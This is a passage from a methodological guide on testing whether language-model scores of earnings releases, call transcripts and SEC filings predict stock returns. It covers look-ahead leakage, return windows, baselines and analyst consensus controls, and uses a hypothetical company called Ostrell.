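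For an SEC filing, the acceptance time can serve as the release time. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose the return for 45,964 quarterly reports (10-Qs) from 2001 to 2024. If the filing date is a trading day and the SEC accepted the report before the regular close, the paper uses that day's return. Otherwise, or if the acceptance time is missing, it uses the return on the next trading day after the filing date. This rule never matches a filing with a trading session that ended before the filing was public. But if a report was accepted at 8:00 a.m. on a trading day and that time is missing from the data, the test uses the next trading day's return and misses the first day of trading on the report.

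The comparison with the market close has to use the acceptance date as well as the time. In EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, a report submitted after 17:30 usually gets the next business day as its filing date. If the SEC accepts a 10-Q at 18:00 on Tuesday, both the filing date and the reaction day are Wednesday. Code that starts from the filing date and moves forward a day because 18:00 is after the 16:00 close will wrongly assign Thursday.

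An acceptance time dates only the filing. If Ostrell files its 10-Q a week after its press release, its announcement return is still Wednesday's 5.9%. The return on the day the market reacts to the 10-Q reflects only what the filing added and any other news that day. When a company issues both on the same evening, daily returns cannot separate the effect of the filing from that of the press release.

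When a company holds its call much later than the release, the transcript can contain the outcome that the model is supposed to explain. Suppose Ostrell had held its call at 8:30 on Thursday. By then the analysts would have seen Wednesday's gain, and one of them might have asked why the shares had jumped. A researcher could still test the press release against Wednesday's return, but the call would need its own window, from Wednesday's close to Thursday's.

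A milder version of the problem can arise on the same evening. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev found in *Warp Speed Price Moves* that prices almost always jump immediately after an earnings release, including in after-hours trading. Analysts on Ostrell's 17:00 call could therefore already know which way the shares had moved. Researchers can remove transcript passages that refer to the share price and check whether the result still holds.

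Transcripts can also change after publication, because a vendor may replace a quick draft with a corrected version. An archive downloaded years later may hold only the correction. A draft might have "fifty" where the executive said "fifteen", or credit a manager's answer to an analyst. The corrected text is better for explaining a return because it is closer to what people said, but a trading test needs the draft and the time it arrived. If the old drafts are lost, the researcher can collect drafts of new calls, score each draft and its correction, and count how often the difference would have changed a trade.

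### How long the window should be

Ending the window at the close of the reaction day keeps out most other news. Each further day adds ordinary price movement that has nothing to do with the announcement. Suppose that abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 6% on the reaction day and 2% on every other day, and are independent from day to day. A signal explains 5% of the variance on the reaction day and nothing afterwards. Over a window with k extra days, its R-squared is:

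R²(k) = 0.05 × 6² / (6² + k × 2²)

Adding two days to the return window reduces the R-squared from 5% to 4.1%, and adding 60 days reduces it to 0.65%. Two studies with equally good signals can therefore report very different results only because their return windows differ.

A longer return window also takes in other news, such as analysts' upgrades and downgrades. In the sample that Bradley and colleagues studied, 26% of upgrades and 29% of downgrades fell within a three-day window around earnings or guidance, so a return over those three days may partly be a reaction to the analysts.

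A longer window can capture slow reactions. Lyle and colleagues found that news released before the open had a smaller effect on the first day than news released after the previous close, and a larger effect over the following days. Volatility also stayed higher after the pre-open releases for at least four trading days. They attribute these differences to how long investors have to think before the market opens. Ostrell's investors had more than 17 hours, while a release at 7:00 leaves two and a half.

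A one-day window captures less of the reaction for companies that report in the morning. It makes sense to report results for morning and evening releases separately, and to add a second window that ends a few days later. The researcher should fix both windows before looking at the results, because trying several lengths and reporting the best one can also make a worthless signal look predictive.

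Starting the window earlier is harder to justify. Many studies measure returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, which protects against dating errors but includes returns from before the text existed. Those earlier returns may not be random. Chen, Cohen and Wang (2021) found in *Famous Firms, Earnings Clusters, and the Stock Market* that the whole US market tends to rise in the 24 hours before several famous companies report on the same evening. Subtracting the index's return removes much of this effect, but a study with reliable timestamps doesn't need to include that day.

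Releases during trading hours need separate treatment because the return from the previous close includes several hours of trading before the news. If Ostrell had issued its release at 14:00 on Tuesday with its shares at 101.50, only about 0.5 percentage points of that day's 2.0% gain would have come afterwards. It is best to measure the return from the last trade before the release. Researchers without intraday prices can leave these companies out of a recent sample and lose few announcements, but they would lose about a fifth of a sample from 2000. According to deHaan and colleagues, the share of announcements made during trading hours fell from 21.5% in 2000 to 2.2% in 2011.

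The end of the window may also need to move. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Timing of Earnings Announcements*, found that prices reacted further the day after a release during trading hours. Among companies with the best earnings surprises, the average abnormal return on the announcement day was 1.69% for releases during trading hours and 3.39% for other releases. However, Michaely and colleagues used IBES times, which put about half of all announcements in 1999 to 2001 within trading hours, more than twice the share that deHaan and colleagues found for 2000 by requiring two sources to agree. Late timestamps probably explain part of the gap, which would mean that some of the releases counted as daytime came out overnight.

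### Release dates as information

Companies choose when to report, and their timing can be related to the results. deHaan and colleagues found that earnings surprises were on average 70% lower when companies reported after the close, and lower still on Fridays. Surprises were also lower on days when many companies reported. The researchers favour the explanation that managers try to release bad news when fewer people are paying attention. News coverage and 8-K downloads did fall after hours and on busy days, though attention was no lower on Fridays.

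Other researchers doubt that opportunistic timing is common. Michaely and colleagues found better earnings surprises outside trading hours than during them, although their comparison differs because it groups morning and evening releases together. In a later paper, *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016), they concluded that only Friday-evening announcements look opportunistic. Brandner, Theissen and Palan (2023) cite several studies in which the effects of weekday and time of day disappear after controlling for the type of company.

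If certain kinds of companies report on Friday evenings and do badly, a text model can appear skilful by identifying those companies, whatever their managers' motives for the timing. Researchers can easily check for this by comparing results among announcements made in the same session and on the same weekday.

The bigger danger is using an announcement date before anyone knew it. Of the companies that deHaan and colleagues studied, 52.8% changed the weekday of their announcement from one quarter to the next, and 15% switched between announcing before, during and after trading hours. Most changes are probably innocent. IBM, for example, reports on the fifteenth or sixteenth working day but generally avoids Mondays, Fridays and holidays. Companies confirmed the date an average of 15.7 days ahead, and 3.4% confirmed it only on the day itself. Shorter notice tended to come before worse news.

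The date a company schedules for its announcement can also help predict the news. Johnson and So (2018) found in *Time Will Tell* that companies that scheduled their announcements later than expected reported worse news than those that scheduled them earlier. Share prices did not reflect this until the announcement, even though the schedule had been public for weeks. A test that uses the final date before the company had announced it can therefore gain some predictive power from the date itself.

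Suppose that on 7 April a calendar lists the 20th as Ostrell's expected reporting date, and on 10 April the company confirms the 27th. A forecast made on 7 April has to use the 20th. The model may use the new date only from 10 April, when the delay becomes public. But most databases keep only the date on which the company actually reported. A researcher who calculates "days since the end of the quarter" from that date, or puts it in the model's prompt, gives the 7 April forecast information about the delay that no investor had. The same problem arises with the number of other companies reporting that day and with whether the release will come before the open or after the close.

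The right source is an archive of the earnings calendar as it stood each day, including dates that later changed. Without one, the researcher can estimate each date from the company's earlier announcements and base the simulated trades on the estimate. Some of those trades will miss the announcement, as they would have for an investor with the same information.

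## Accounting for information that was public or priced before the announcement

The earnings calendar is one of many inputs that can leak later information into a test. Company databases, web pages and news archives change over time, so a model that reads today's version may use facts that nobody had at the decision time. Even when every input has the right date, a signal can mislead if the text repeats what investors had known and acted on for weeks.

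### Freezing the information set

To limit a test to what a forecaster could have known, the researcher records when each input became public and uses only those that were public by the decision time. *OpenPM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage portfolios, applies this rule to every field in its data. It also freezes its dataset and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the files' contents, so that anyone can check that the data has not changed.

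Most financial records have several dates, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, distinguishes the end of the accounting period, the disclosure date, the effective date and the date of the last update. Ostrell's quarter may end on 31 March, but if the company reports on 27 April, the quarter's sales belong in the information set only from 27 April. The date of the last update does not show when the information first appeared. The rule of using only information available at the time also applies to the data that a researcher uses to select companies. A test limited to today's members of the S&P 500 favours companies that later did well enough to join the index or stay in it.

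The same item can first become public in the earnings release one year and in the 10-K another. In 2004, Gulfmark Offshore left its total assets out of its 26 February earnings release and published them in its 10-K on 15 March, according to *Anomaly Time* (2019). By 2018, its earnings release included them. A researcher who assumed that the whole balance sheet came out with earnings would have used the 2004 figure 18 days before it was public.

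Tests should use the figures a company first published instead of later revisions. Suppose a company reports annual sales of $500 million in January and corrects them to $480 million in August. A database that keeps only the latest figure will show $480 million for January, so a forecast dated April would use information about an accounting problem that wasn't corrected until August. The original press release or filing usually still has the first figure.

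Some systems let the model search the web for background before it scores a text. Researchers usually restrict these searches by date, but later information often gets through. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the restriction on 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, then had a language model check the results for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The percentages were higher with DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55%.

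Some pages had changed since publication but kept their old dates. Others were unchanged except for a sidebar with links to recent stories. An article from 2016 about North Korean missiles, for example, came with a snippet about a launch in December 2023. Later information appeared in 46% of the Google pages for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for 2025. A text signal that relies on live search may therefore look strongest in the earliest years of a backtest.

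El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaked pages helped a model's forecasts. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked major information. The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because they used only questions for which some page gave away the answer and gave the model the leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them.

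Even if every updated page were removed, the search engine's ranking would still reflect what became important later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" restricted to dates before 2022. It returned mostly articles about conflict in the Middle East, while a search for "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date. Similarly, a search for old articles about a company might favour those about a product that later failed.

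*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds checks to the date filter, including a language model that screens each page for signs of later events. These checks should catch many updated pages, but they cannot correct the ranking. A safer approach is to search only a private archive of texts saved at the time. *Point-in-Time Financial RAG with Frozen LLMs and Market-Feedback Adaptive Retrieval* (2026) uses a store of timestamped news and filing passages, and a filing passage is eligible only if the SEC accepted the filing before the prediction time.

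The last step is to save exactly what the model read and audit it. *Alpha-R1* (2025), a study of stock selection with language models, audited all 2,690 text files its system used over two years. A program flagged every mention of a date later than the file's own date, 632 in all, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They found scheduled events, scanning errors and a mistyped year, but no later information. A date scan would miss an updated paragraph that mentions no date, so it makes sense to also search the files for later facts, such as the earnings figure the company went on to report.

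### How old news gets into a text signal

Even if no later information leaks into the test, much of what managers say at an announcement is already known. Suppose a company raised its sales forecast in March and its shares rose 8% that week. In April, the press release repeats the forecast and the chief executive talks about a strong spring. A language model gives the earnings call a high score, but investors had already priced in this news in March. Across many companies, such scores would be correlated with recent returns, and they could predict later returns simply because of momentum, the tendency of recent stock returns to continue.

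Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport*, separated the content that a press release and a call have in common from the content found in only one of them. They studied 100,570 announcements from 2009 to 2023 and used only the question-and-answer part of each call. FinBERT turned each paragraph into an embedding, and optimal transport, a method for matching two sets at the lowest total cost, paired the paragraphs of the two documents. It minimises

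Σ c_ij γ_ij

where c_ij is the cost of matching release paragraph i with call paragraph j, and γ_ij is the weight placed on that match. The cost is low when the two embeddings are similar. All paragraphs in a document carry equal weight, and the method has to assign all of it, so several answers on the call can share one paragraph of the release. Two paragraphs counted as shared if their match was among the strongest 5% in both directions and their similarity was at least 0.7.

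By this measure, about 80% of release paragraphs had a counterpart in the call, and 50% to 60% of call paragraphs had one in the release. For each type of content, the researchers fitted a model of announcement returns on one year's texts and used it to score the next year's. They then tested how much of the variation in returns the scores explained:

| Predictors of the announcement return | R-squared |
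|---|---|
| Earnings surprise only | 2.77% |
| Surprise, whole release and whole call | 5.33% |
| Surprise, shared and unique release content | 3.39% |
| Surprise, shared and unique call content | 5.63% |
| Surprise and all four types of content | 5.66% |

Once the regression includes the call's content, the release adds only 0.03 percentage points. Wu, Tao and colleagues conclude that prices respond mainly to what people say on the call. Daily returns cannot show this, because analysts may ask their questions in reaction to a price jump that followed the release.

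Information that appears in both the release and the call can still be new. A sales figure in both was new when the release came out, perhaps an hour before the call. An answer given only on the call, however, may repeat January's guidance. To find old news, a researcher could instead match the announcement's paragraphs against earlier texts, such as the previous quarter's call and any guidance issued since.

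Splitting the text did change the results for drift. Outside the smallest companies, the score for content unique to the call predicted returns over trading days 2 to 61, while the score for the whole call did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in the unique-content score was associated with a return 0.22 percentage points higher. The evidence is modest because the t-statistic is about 2.3, the R-squared is 0.03%, and the study tested four types of content over two windows and several groups of companies.

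Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, removed known information from the text more directly. They averaged the embeddings of all Reuters articles about a stock in a given month and regressed the average on the stock's industry and already known characteristics. These accounted for about 10% of the variation in the embeddings, and that 10% had little power to predict returns. The remainder predicted monthly returns more than twice as well as the original embeddings. Language models trained only on earlier text gave similar but somewhat weaker results. Removing known information can therefore strengthen a text signal, although the size of the gain may differ for earnings announcements.

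### Testing what moves the model's score

A researcher can also test directly whether a model responds to old information. In *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, Khaybullina (2026) wrote artificial earnings announcements and asked six small open models whether the stock's abnormal return on the next trading day would be positive. Each prompt gave the stock's return over the previous 20 days, a comment on the results, and the reported and expected earnings.

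Khaybullina reversed each of these inputs separately. The past return was a gain or a loss of the same size, between 3% and 12%. The comment was upbeat or gloomy, and Khaybullina told the models that it contained no new facts. Reported earnings stayed fixed while the consensus moved from below them to above them, which turned a beat into a miss. Each model received 384 combinations, with the answer labels A and B in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points each positive input added to the model's probability of a positive answer, compared with its negative version. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked only whether earnings had beaten or missed the consensus, where guessing would give 50%.

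| Model | Past return | Tone | Earnings surprise | Beat or miss identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 4.0 | -0.2 | 55% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 | 0.2 | -0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.6 | 30.4 | -0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.3 | 6.5 | -0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96% |

The four smallest models could barely tell a beat from a miss, so it makes sense that the earnings had almost no effect on their forecasts. Phi-3.5-mini's result is more worrying because it identified 84% of beats and misses correctly, yet an empty comment moved its forecast about seven times as much as the earnings surprise did. Only the largest model, with 7.6 billion parameters, relied mainly on the earnings surprise.

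Past returns can carry real information, and the experiment had no actual stock returns to compare with, so these figures do not show that the models would forecast badly. The figures may not apply to larger models, but researchers do use small models for this work, and Ma and colleagues scored calls with one of about four billion parameters. Some of the figures are fragile even for the models tested, since TinyLlama changed its forecast in 83% of cases when the labels A and B swapped places.

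The same experiment works on real announcements. If a prompt includes the recent return, the researcher can reverse its sign, score the text again and count how many scores change. Leaving prices out of the prompt removes the direct effect, but what managers say can still reflect a recent rise in the share price, so the test also has to control for past returns.

### Forecasts that need no text

A text signal adds value only if it improves on forecasts anyone could make without reading the text. One such forecast is that every stock will rise when its company reports. Stocks have earned unusually high returns around earnings announcements, a pattern called the earnings announcement premium. Savor and Wilson (2016), in *Earnings Announcements and Systematic Risk*, put it at 9.9% a year for companies scheduled to report. A model that recommends buying most stocks before their announcements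 earns the premium even if its scores are random.

The US premium seems to have shrunk a great deal. *The Disappearing Earnings Announcement Premium* (Heitz, Narayanamoorthy and Zekhnini, 2020) compares stocks with an announcement in a given week with stocks without one. With every stock weighted equally, the announcing stocks earned 43.4 basis points more per week from 1994 to 2003, but 0.3 basis points more from 2005 to 2016. With larger companies weighted more heavily, the difference fell from 32.6 to 8.7 basis points, and the later figure was not statistically different from zero.

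Heitz and colleagues attribute the change to a 2004 rule that required companies to report more events on Form 8-K and to do so sooner. This left less uncertainty for the earnings announcement to resolve. In support, they find that the earlier premium came from companies that had filed no 8-Ks. The premium also persisted after 2004 in the nine other countries they examined, which makes worldwide changes in trading an unlikely cause.

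The test should still account for the premium, because the US data end in 2016 and other markets differ. After 2004, the UK premium was 88 basis points in the announcement week. The researcher should estimate the premium from the sample, as the return from buying every stock before its announcement. Wang's trading agents failed to beat this strategy. Ranking companies against others with the same reaction day also removes the premium, since all of them are announcing.

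The right baselines also depend on the outcome being predicted. For the direction of a return, they include the stock's returns over the past month and the past year. For volatility, the natural baseline is the average size of the company's last few announcement returns, ignoring their sign. If Ostrell's shares have moved by about 6% after each of the last eight reports, a model can forecast another 6% move without using the transcript.

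Other baselines come from published research on characteristics that predict returns, such as low valuations or high profitability. Engelberg, McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Anomalies and News*, studied 97 of these predictors in US data from 1979 to 2013. For each stock and month, they counted the predictors that favoured buying the stock and subtracted those that favoured selling it. A stock with a net count of ten earned an extra 3.84 basis points on an ordinary day and 25.48 on an earnings announcement day, more than six times as much.

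The usual calculation of abnormal returns does not correct for this. Suppose a language model gives high scores to companies for which these predictors already forecast high returns. A model of normal returns fitted to ordinary days would subtract the 3.84 basis points and leave the other 21.64, which would look like the contribution of the text. The researcher has to estimate the predictors' effect on announcement days specifically.

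Engelberg and colleagues think predictors earn more on announcement days because the news corrects investors' mistaken expectations. Analysts' earnings forecasts were too low for the stocks the predictors favoured and too high for the others, which fits this explanation. But they also show that a worthless predictor, found by trying many variables on the same data, would earn more on those days too. A stock that rose in a given month probably had good news that month, so any variable that happened to pick rising stocks will seem to work best on news days. Their own result survived controls for this effect. A text signal chosen from many prompts could produce the same pattern, so large returns at announcements alone are not evidence of skill.

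Returns also follow a cycle between announcements. Linnainmaa and Zhang (2018), in *The Earnings Announcement Return Cycle*, studied US stocks with at least five analysts from 1985 to 2016. The stocks did well from one to four weeks after an announcement and poorly from seven to ten weeks after it. Buying them in the good weeks and selling them short in the bad ones earned 0.71% a month after adjusting for standard risk factors (t = 6.02).

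Analysts' optimism follows a similar cycle. Most of their forecast revisions are upward around an announcement, but only 37% are eight weeks later. When Linnainmaa and Zhang left out the three days around each revision, the strategy's return fell by almost half. Revisions accounted for all of the poor returns late in the cycle but almost none of the good returns early in it, which remain unexplained. The cycle was largely absent among stocks that few analysts followed.

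This cycle can look like skill in a drift test. If a model scores news throughout the quarter and tends to give higher scores just after announcements, the stocks it scores highly will do better because of where they are in the cycle. Comparing only stocks that are the same number of days past their last announcement removes this effect.

To combine the baselines, the researcher can fit two forecasts on earlier announcements and compare them on later ones:

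without text: r_i = a + c_1 x_i1 + … + c_k x_ik + e_i

with text: r_i = a + b s_i + c_1 x_i1 + … + c_k x_ik + e_i

Here r_i is the return at announcement i, s_i is the text signal, and x_i1 to x_ik are the baselines, such as past returns and the published predictors. The software estimates a and the c coefficients separately for each equation. The incremental value of the text is how much the second forecast improves on the first for the later announcements. Prior analyst actions and news from other companies also belong among the baselines, but they need their own controls.

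### Leaks before the release

Sometimes traders get the announcement itself early. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into three of the largest newswires and read press releases that companies had uploaded but not yet published. The hackers sold the releases to traders, who had a few hours to trade on them before the market closed. The traders made more than $100 million in all. Align Technology's shares, for example, traded below $46 on 17 October 2013, while some of these traders were buying, and closed at $57.98 the next day.

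Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, used the scheme as a natural experiment. The hackers gained and lost access to each newswire at different times, so the researchers could compare exposed announcements with unexposed ones. Their 2026 lecture slides, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades*, give results for about 44,000 announcements. When the hackers had access, the overnight return responded about 15% less to a given earnings surprise, because part of the reaction had already happened that afternoon. The response to the wording of the release, which the researchers scored separately, was also about 15% weaker. For the trades the SEC prosecuted, the reduction was as large as 50%.

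A leak makes a text signal look worse in a test of announcement returns, because the return is measured from the last close before the announcement and misses the part of the reaction that came earlier. It can also make a forecast look better if the model uses prices from the afternoon before the announcement, since those prices already reflect some of the leaked news.

### What a price run-up can prove

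A run-up, a price move before the announcement in the direction of the news, does not prove there was a leak. The 2019 draft of the hacking study tested how well a stock's return on the afternoon before a release predicted the earnings surprise. The coefficient was 2.7 when the hackers had no access and 7.8 when they did. Prices therefore reflected some of the news before the release even without hacking, as they did in MacKinlay's sample, because investors learn from other sources during the quarter.

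The case for a leak is convincing because the researchers knew when the hackers had access, and the extra predictive power appeared in the afternoon but not in the morning, when most companies had not yet uploaded their releases. Without evidence of this kind, a run-up shows only that some of the news was already in the price.

The absence of a run-up is also weak evidence that nothing leaked. In the 2019 draft, the hackers' effect on prices appeared only in stocks with high institutional ownership and coverage by at least five analysts, so information about other companies could have leaked without noticeably moving their shares.

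If a text signal is correlated with the run-up, at least part of it probably overlaps with information that investors already had. The rest may still be new, which is why the run-up belongs among the baselines. (It can also serve as a placebo outcome, a use that comes up later with other placebo tests.)

Controlling for the run-up can remove real foresight, however. Suppose a model gives Ostrell a high score on 6 April, based on news about its suppliers, when the shares close at 94. Over the next three weeks investors reach the same conclusion, and by the last close before the release the shares are at 102. The score reflected the news before the price did, but a regression that controls for the whole rise from 94 to 102 would attribute the score's predictive power to the rise, and the score could appear to add nothing.

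The solution is to control only for returns up to the decision time. For the score of 6 April, the researcher controls for returns up to that day's close and counts the later rise as part of the outcome. For a score based on the transcript of 27 April, the whole rise has already happened, so the researcher controls for all of it. The later rise can count as part of the outcome for the earlier score only if the researcher can show that the score used nothing published after 6 April.

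Reporting the two parts of the outcome separately also helps. Ostrell's shares gained 8.5% between the score and the last close before the release, and 5.9% from that close to the close of the reaction day. If scores like this one predict only the first part, the model is good at predicting what investors will learn before an announcement, but there is no evidence that it can forecast the announcement return.

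## Separating the text from what analysts had already done

Suppose several analysts raise their forecasts for Ostrell in April and the company then announces a good quarter. A language model's high score for the transcript may reflect only what those analysts had already written. To check, the researcher has to reconstruct what analysts thought at the decision time, then test whether the score improves a return forecast that already includes their views.

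### Rebuilding the consensus

The researcher builds the consensus from individual forecasts because a vendor's ready-made consensus may include some from outside the relevant period, as Matera notes. For each analyst, the researcher keeps the latest forecast issued before the decision time and drops it if it is older than a fixed limit, commonly 90 days. The consensus is the median of the remaining forecasts. Matera and *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* both select forecasts this way. Wu, Tao and colleagues instead take the median of all forecasts from the 90 days, so an analyst who revised twice counts three times.

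The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose four analysts published these forecasts of Ostrell's earnings per share before the release on 27 April:

| Analyst | Date | Forecast | Use on 27 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 January | $0.80 | Dropped, 105 days old |
| B | 2 February | $0.90 | Replaced by a later forecast |
| B | 9 March | $0.96 | Replaced by a later forecast |
| B | 19 April | $1.04 | Kept |
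| C | 10 February | $0.94 | Kept |
| D | 22 April | $1.06 | Kept |

The median of the three remaining forecasts is $1.04, so if Ostrell reports $1.06, the surprise is two cents. Using all five forecasts from the 90 days would lower the consensus to $0.96 and raise the surprise to ten cents. Keeping analyst A's old forecast alongside the latest ones from B, C and D would give a consensus of $0.99 and a surprise of seven cents. In both cases the surprise would include news that B and D had published days before the release.

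The consensus also depends on the decision time. On 6 April, A's forecast was 84 days old and still counted, B's latest was $0.96, and D had published nothing, so the consensus was $0.94. A researcher testing a signal dated 6 April has to use that figure. The signal might have predicted the ten-cent rise that followed.

Two smaller errors are easy to make. After a two-for-one stock split, an old forecast of $2.00 a share is equivalent to $1.00, so Matera converts forecasts and reported earnings to the same share count. Matera also recalculates the earnings surprise, because a standard dataset matched to the month before the call would have supplied the previous quarter's surprise.

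Even a carefully built consensus can miss information that investors already have. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) splits the earnings surprise into a part that a model could forecast in advance and a remainder. The extra part that a more thorough model could forecast had a much smaller association with the announcement return than the remainder, probably because investors had already priced some of it in. A signal can therefore predict earnings surprises well but returns badly, and including the surprise in a regression does not account for everything investors knew.

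### Recommendations and their altered history

A recommendation's level and a recent change in it carry different information, so the researcher should treat the average level and recent changes as separate variables. Investors have had plenty of time to act on a "buy" that a broker has repeated for two years, but perhaps not on last week's upgrade from "hold" to "buy". Some changes don't reflect a new opinion of the stock. Many brokers switched from five ratings to three in 2002, for example, and Bradley and colleagues left out the resulting upgrades and downgrades.

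A researcher can follow these rules and still go wrong if the database's records have changed since the event. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven copies of the IBES recommendations file downloaded between 2000 and 2007. From one copy to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records for the same period differed. Some recommendations had changed level, and others had appeared, vanished or lost the analyst's name.

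Many of the deletions came from a table that translated each broker's wording into a five-point scale. When a clerk overwrote an old wording with a new one, every past recommendation in the old wording disappeared. In September 2001 the database lost all 1,716 of one broker's "market perform" recommendations, which came back only in November 2002.

The changes to the records also affected results. Ljungqvist and colleagues found that the average three-day return around an upgrade was 2.30% in the 2004 copy and 3.02% in a corrected 2007 copy. Recommendations far from the consensus, which are most likely to matter in a test, were overrepresented among the altered records.

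Thomson Financial, which ran IBES, fixed the process in 2007, so a fresh download is safer than an old one. But the 2007 file still contained past ratings that brokers had asked Thomson to restate on new scales, and Ljungqvist and colleagues had to reverse the changes to recover the original opinions. The earnings forecasts in IBES have also changed between versions. A researcher should keep the downloaded file, record the download date and, if possible, compare the file with another copy.

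### The incremental regression

To test the text against the analysts, the researcher regresses the abnormal return on both together:

AR_i = a + b TEXT_i + c_1 SURPRISE_i + c_2 REVISION_i + c_3 REC_i + c_4 TARGET_i + e_i

Here AR_i is the abnormal return at announcement i, TEXT_i is the text signal and SURPRISE_i is the earnings surprise. REVISION_i is the change in the consensus over a fixed period before the decision time, say 30 days, divided by the share price. REC_i is the number of upgrades minus downgrades in that period, and TARGET_i is the average percentage change in analysts' price targets. The regression also includes past returns and the other baselines. The coefficient b measures the text's incremental value. If the signal is dated before the release, SURPRISE_i has to be omitted because nobody knew it yet.

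A simple case with two predictors shows how much this can change the result. Suppose the return has a correlation of 0.10 with the text signal and 0.20 with the revision, and the signal and the revision have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. If every variable has a standard deviation of one, the slope on the signal is:

b = (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0 / 0.75 = 0

The signal adds nothing for someone who already has the revision, even though it would look useful if tested alone and its correlation would be highly significant over thousands of announcements. If the signal's correlation with the revision were 0.30 instead of 0.50, its slope would be 0.044, and the text would add some information beyond the revision. A signal with a slope of zero could still help an investor without access to analysts' forecasts, but it would not show that the model had extracted information the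 analysts missed.

Errors in the analyst data can make a worthless signal look valuable. In *Out of Control*, a guide to control variables in accounting research, Whited, Swanquist and colleagues (2022) warn that a badly measured control removes only part of the effect it is meant to remove. Suppose that missing or misdated forecasts leave the recorded revision with a correlation of 0.80 with the true one. The recorded revision's correlation then falls to 0.16 with the return and to 0.40 with the signal, and the slope on the signal rises from zero to 0.043. With 10,000 independent announcements, that slope would be about four standard errors above zero.

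A forecasting test has to fit the coefficients on earlier data:

1. On announcements from earlier years, regress the return on the analyst variables, and separately regress the text signal on them.
2. Apply both sets of coefficients, unchanged, to the next year's announcements.
3. Subtract the predicted values. This leaves the part of the return that analysts' actions did not predict and the part of the signal that they do not account for.
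4. Calculate the rank correlation between these two residuals among companies with the same reaction day, then move forward a year and repeat.

Adjusting only the return would shrink any true slope by a quarter, given a correlation of 0.50 between the signal and the revision. The fit also has to leave out returns that were not complete when the test year began, such as the 60-day drift after a December announcement.

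### Analysts' opinions inside the transcript

Analysts speak on earnings calls, so a transcript can reveal what they thought of the company beforehand. Keith and Stent (2019), in *Modeling financial analysts' decision making*, studied this in 12,285 calls by S&P 500 companies from 2010 to 2017. They labelled each analyst who asked questions as bearish, neutral or bullish, based on the analyst's recommendation before the call. They then compared these labels with 20 features of the questions, such as positive words, hedging and length.

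Of the 160,816 questioning turns, 59.7% came from bullish analysts and only 4.5% from bearish ones. Bullish analysts tended to speak earlier in the call, with a correlation of -0.10 between bullishness and position in the queue, several times larger in magnitude than for any other feature. Their questions were also slightly more positive, but that correlation was only 0.016.

Keith and Stent then predicted how analysts would change their price targets. For each call, they compared each analyst's target from the three months before the call with the one from the 14 days after it, and averaged the percentage changes. They divided the results into three groups: cuts of more than 1.67%, smaller cuts or no change, and increases. They trained the models on calls from 2010 to 2015, chose settings using calls from 2016, and ran the final test on calls from 2017. Splitting by year kept later calls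 out of the training data, which a random split would not have done.

| Predictor | Accuracy on 1,449 calls from 2017 |
|---|---|
| Always the most common group | 38.7% |
| Market data | 43.5% |
| Word counts from the whole call | 48.2% |
| Word counts from questions and answers only | 38.8% |
| Document embeddings, question features and market data | 46.0% |

Text beat market data by nearly five percentage points, but the comparison gave the text an advantage. The market data consisted of ten figures from the trading day before the call, including the share price, trading volume, volatility and price-earnings ratio. It did not include the earnings surprise, the announcement return or analysts' recent revisions. The transcript contained the quarter's results, which analysts would have responded to even without a call. The study is good early evidence that transcripts help predict analysts'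 actions, but it doesn't show whether they add anything to the press release.

The result on speaking order matters for any model that reads a whole transcript. If managers give the same answers on two calls, but one opens with three bullish analysts congratulating them on a great quarter, a model may score that call higher. The higher score would reflect opinions the analysts had published weeks before. The effect is probably small, since a correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation, but the return correlations that researchers hope to find are often below 0.10.

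The simplest check is to correlate the text signal with the average recommendation before the call. If the two are related, the regression should include the recommendation level. The researcher can also score the managers' answers without the questions, though the answers may still reflect how friendly the questions were. The problem is more direct when the model predicts recommendations themselves, as in an earnings-call study, discussed later, that used analysts' majority recommendations as its target.

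### Giving the model analysts' forecasts

A researcher can put analysts' views in the prompt instead of adjusting for them afterwards. Wang, Ji and colleagues, whose filing-date rule came up earlier, did this in their study of 45,964 quarterly reports. Thirteen language models scored each company's prospects from management's discussion of the quarter, with or without two other blocks of information. One block ranked the company's sales, profits, debt and other accounts against those of companies filing on the same day. The other summarised analysts' recommendations and their forecasts for the next quarter.

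These blocks made five versions of the prompt: the text alone, the accounting ranks alone, the text with either block, and the text with both. Wang, Ji and colleagues measured the rank correlation between scores and abnormal returns among filings with the same reaction day. The table gives the average change across models when they added a block to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Same-day return | Next-day return |
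|---|---|---|
| Accounting ranks added to the text | +0.0089 | +0.0098 |
| Analysts' views added to the text | -0.0003 | +0.0003 |
| Analysts' views added to the text and ranks | -0.0014 | -0.0050 |

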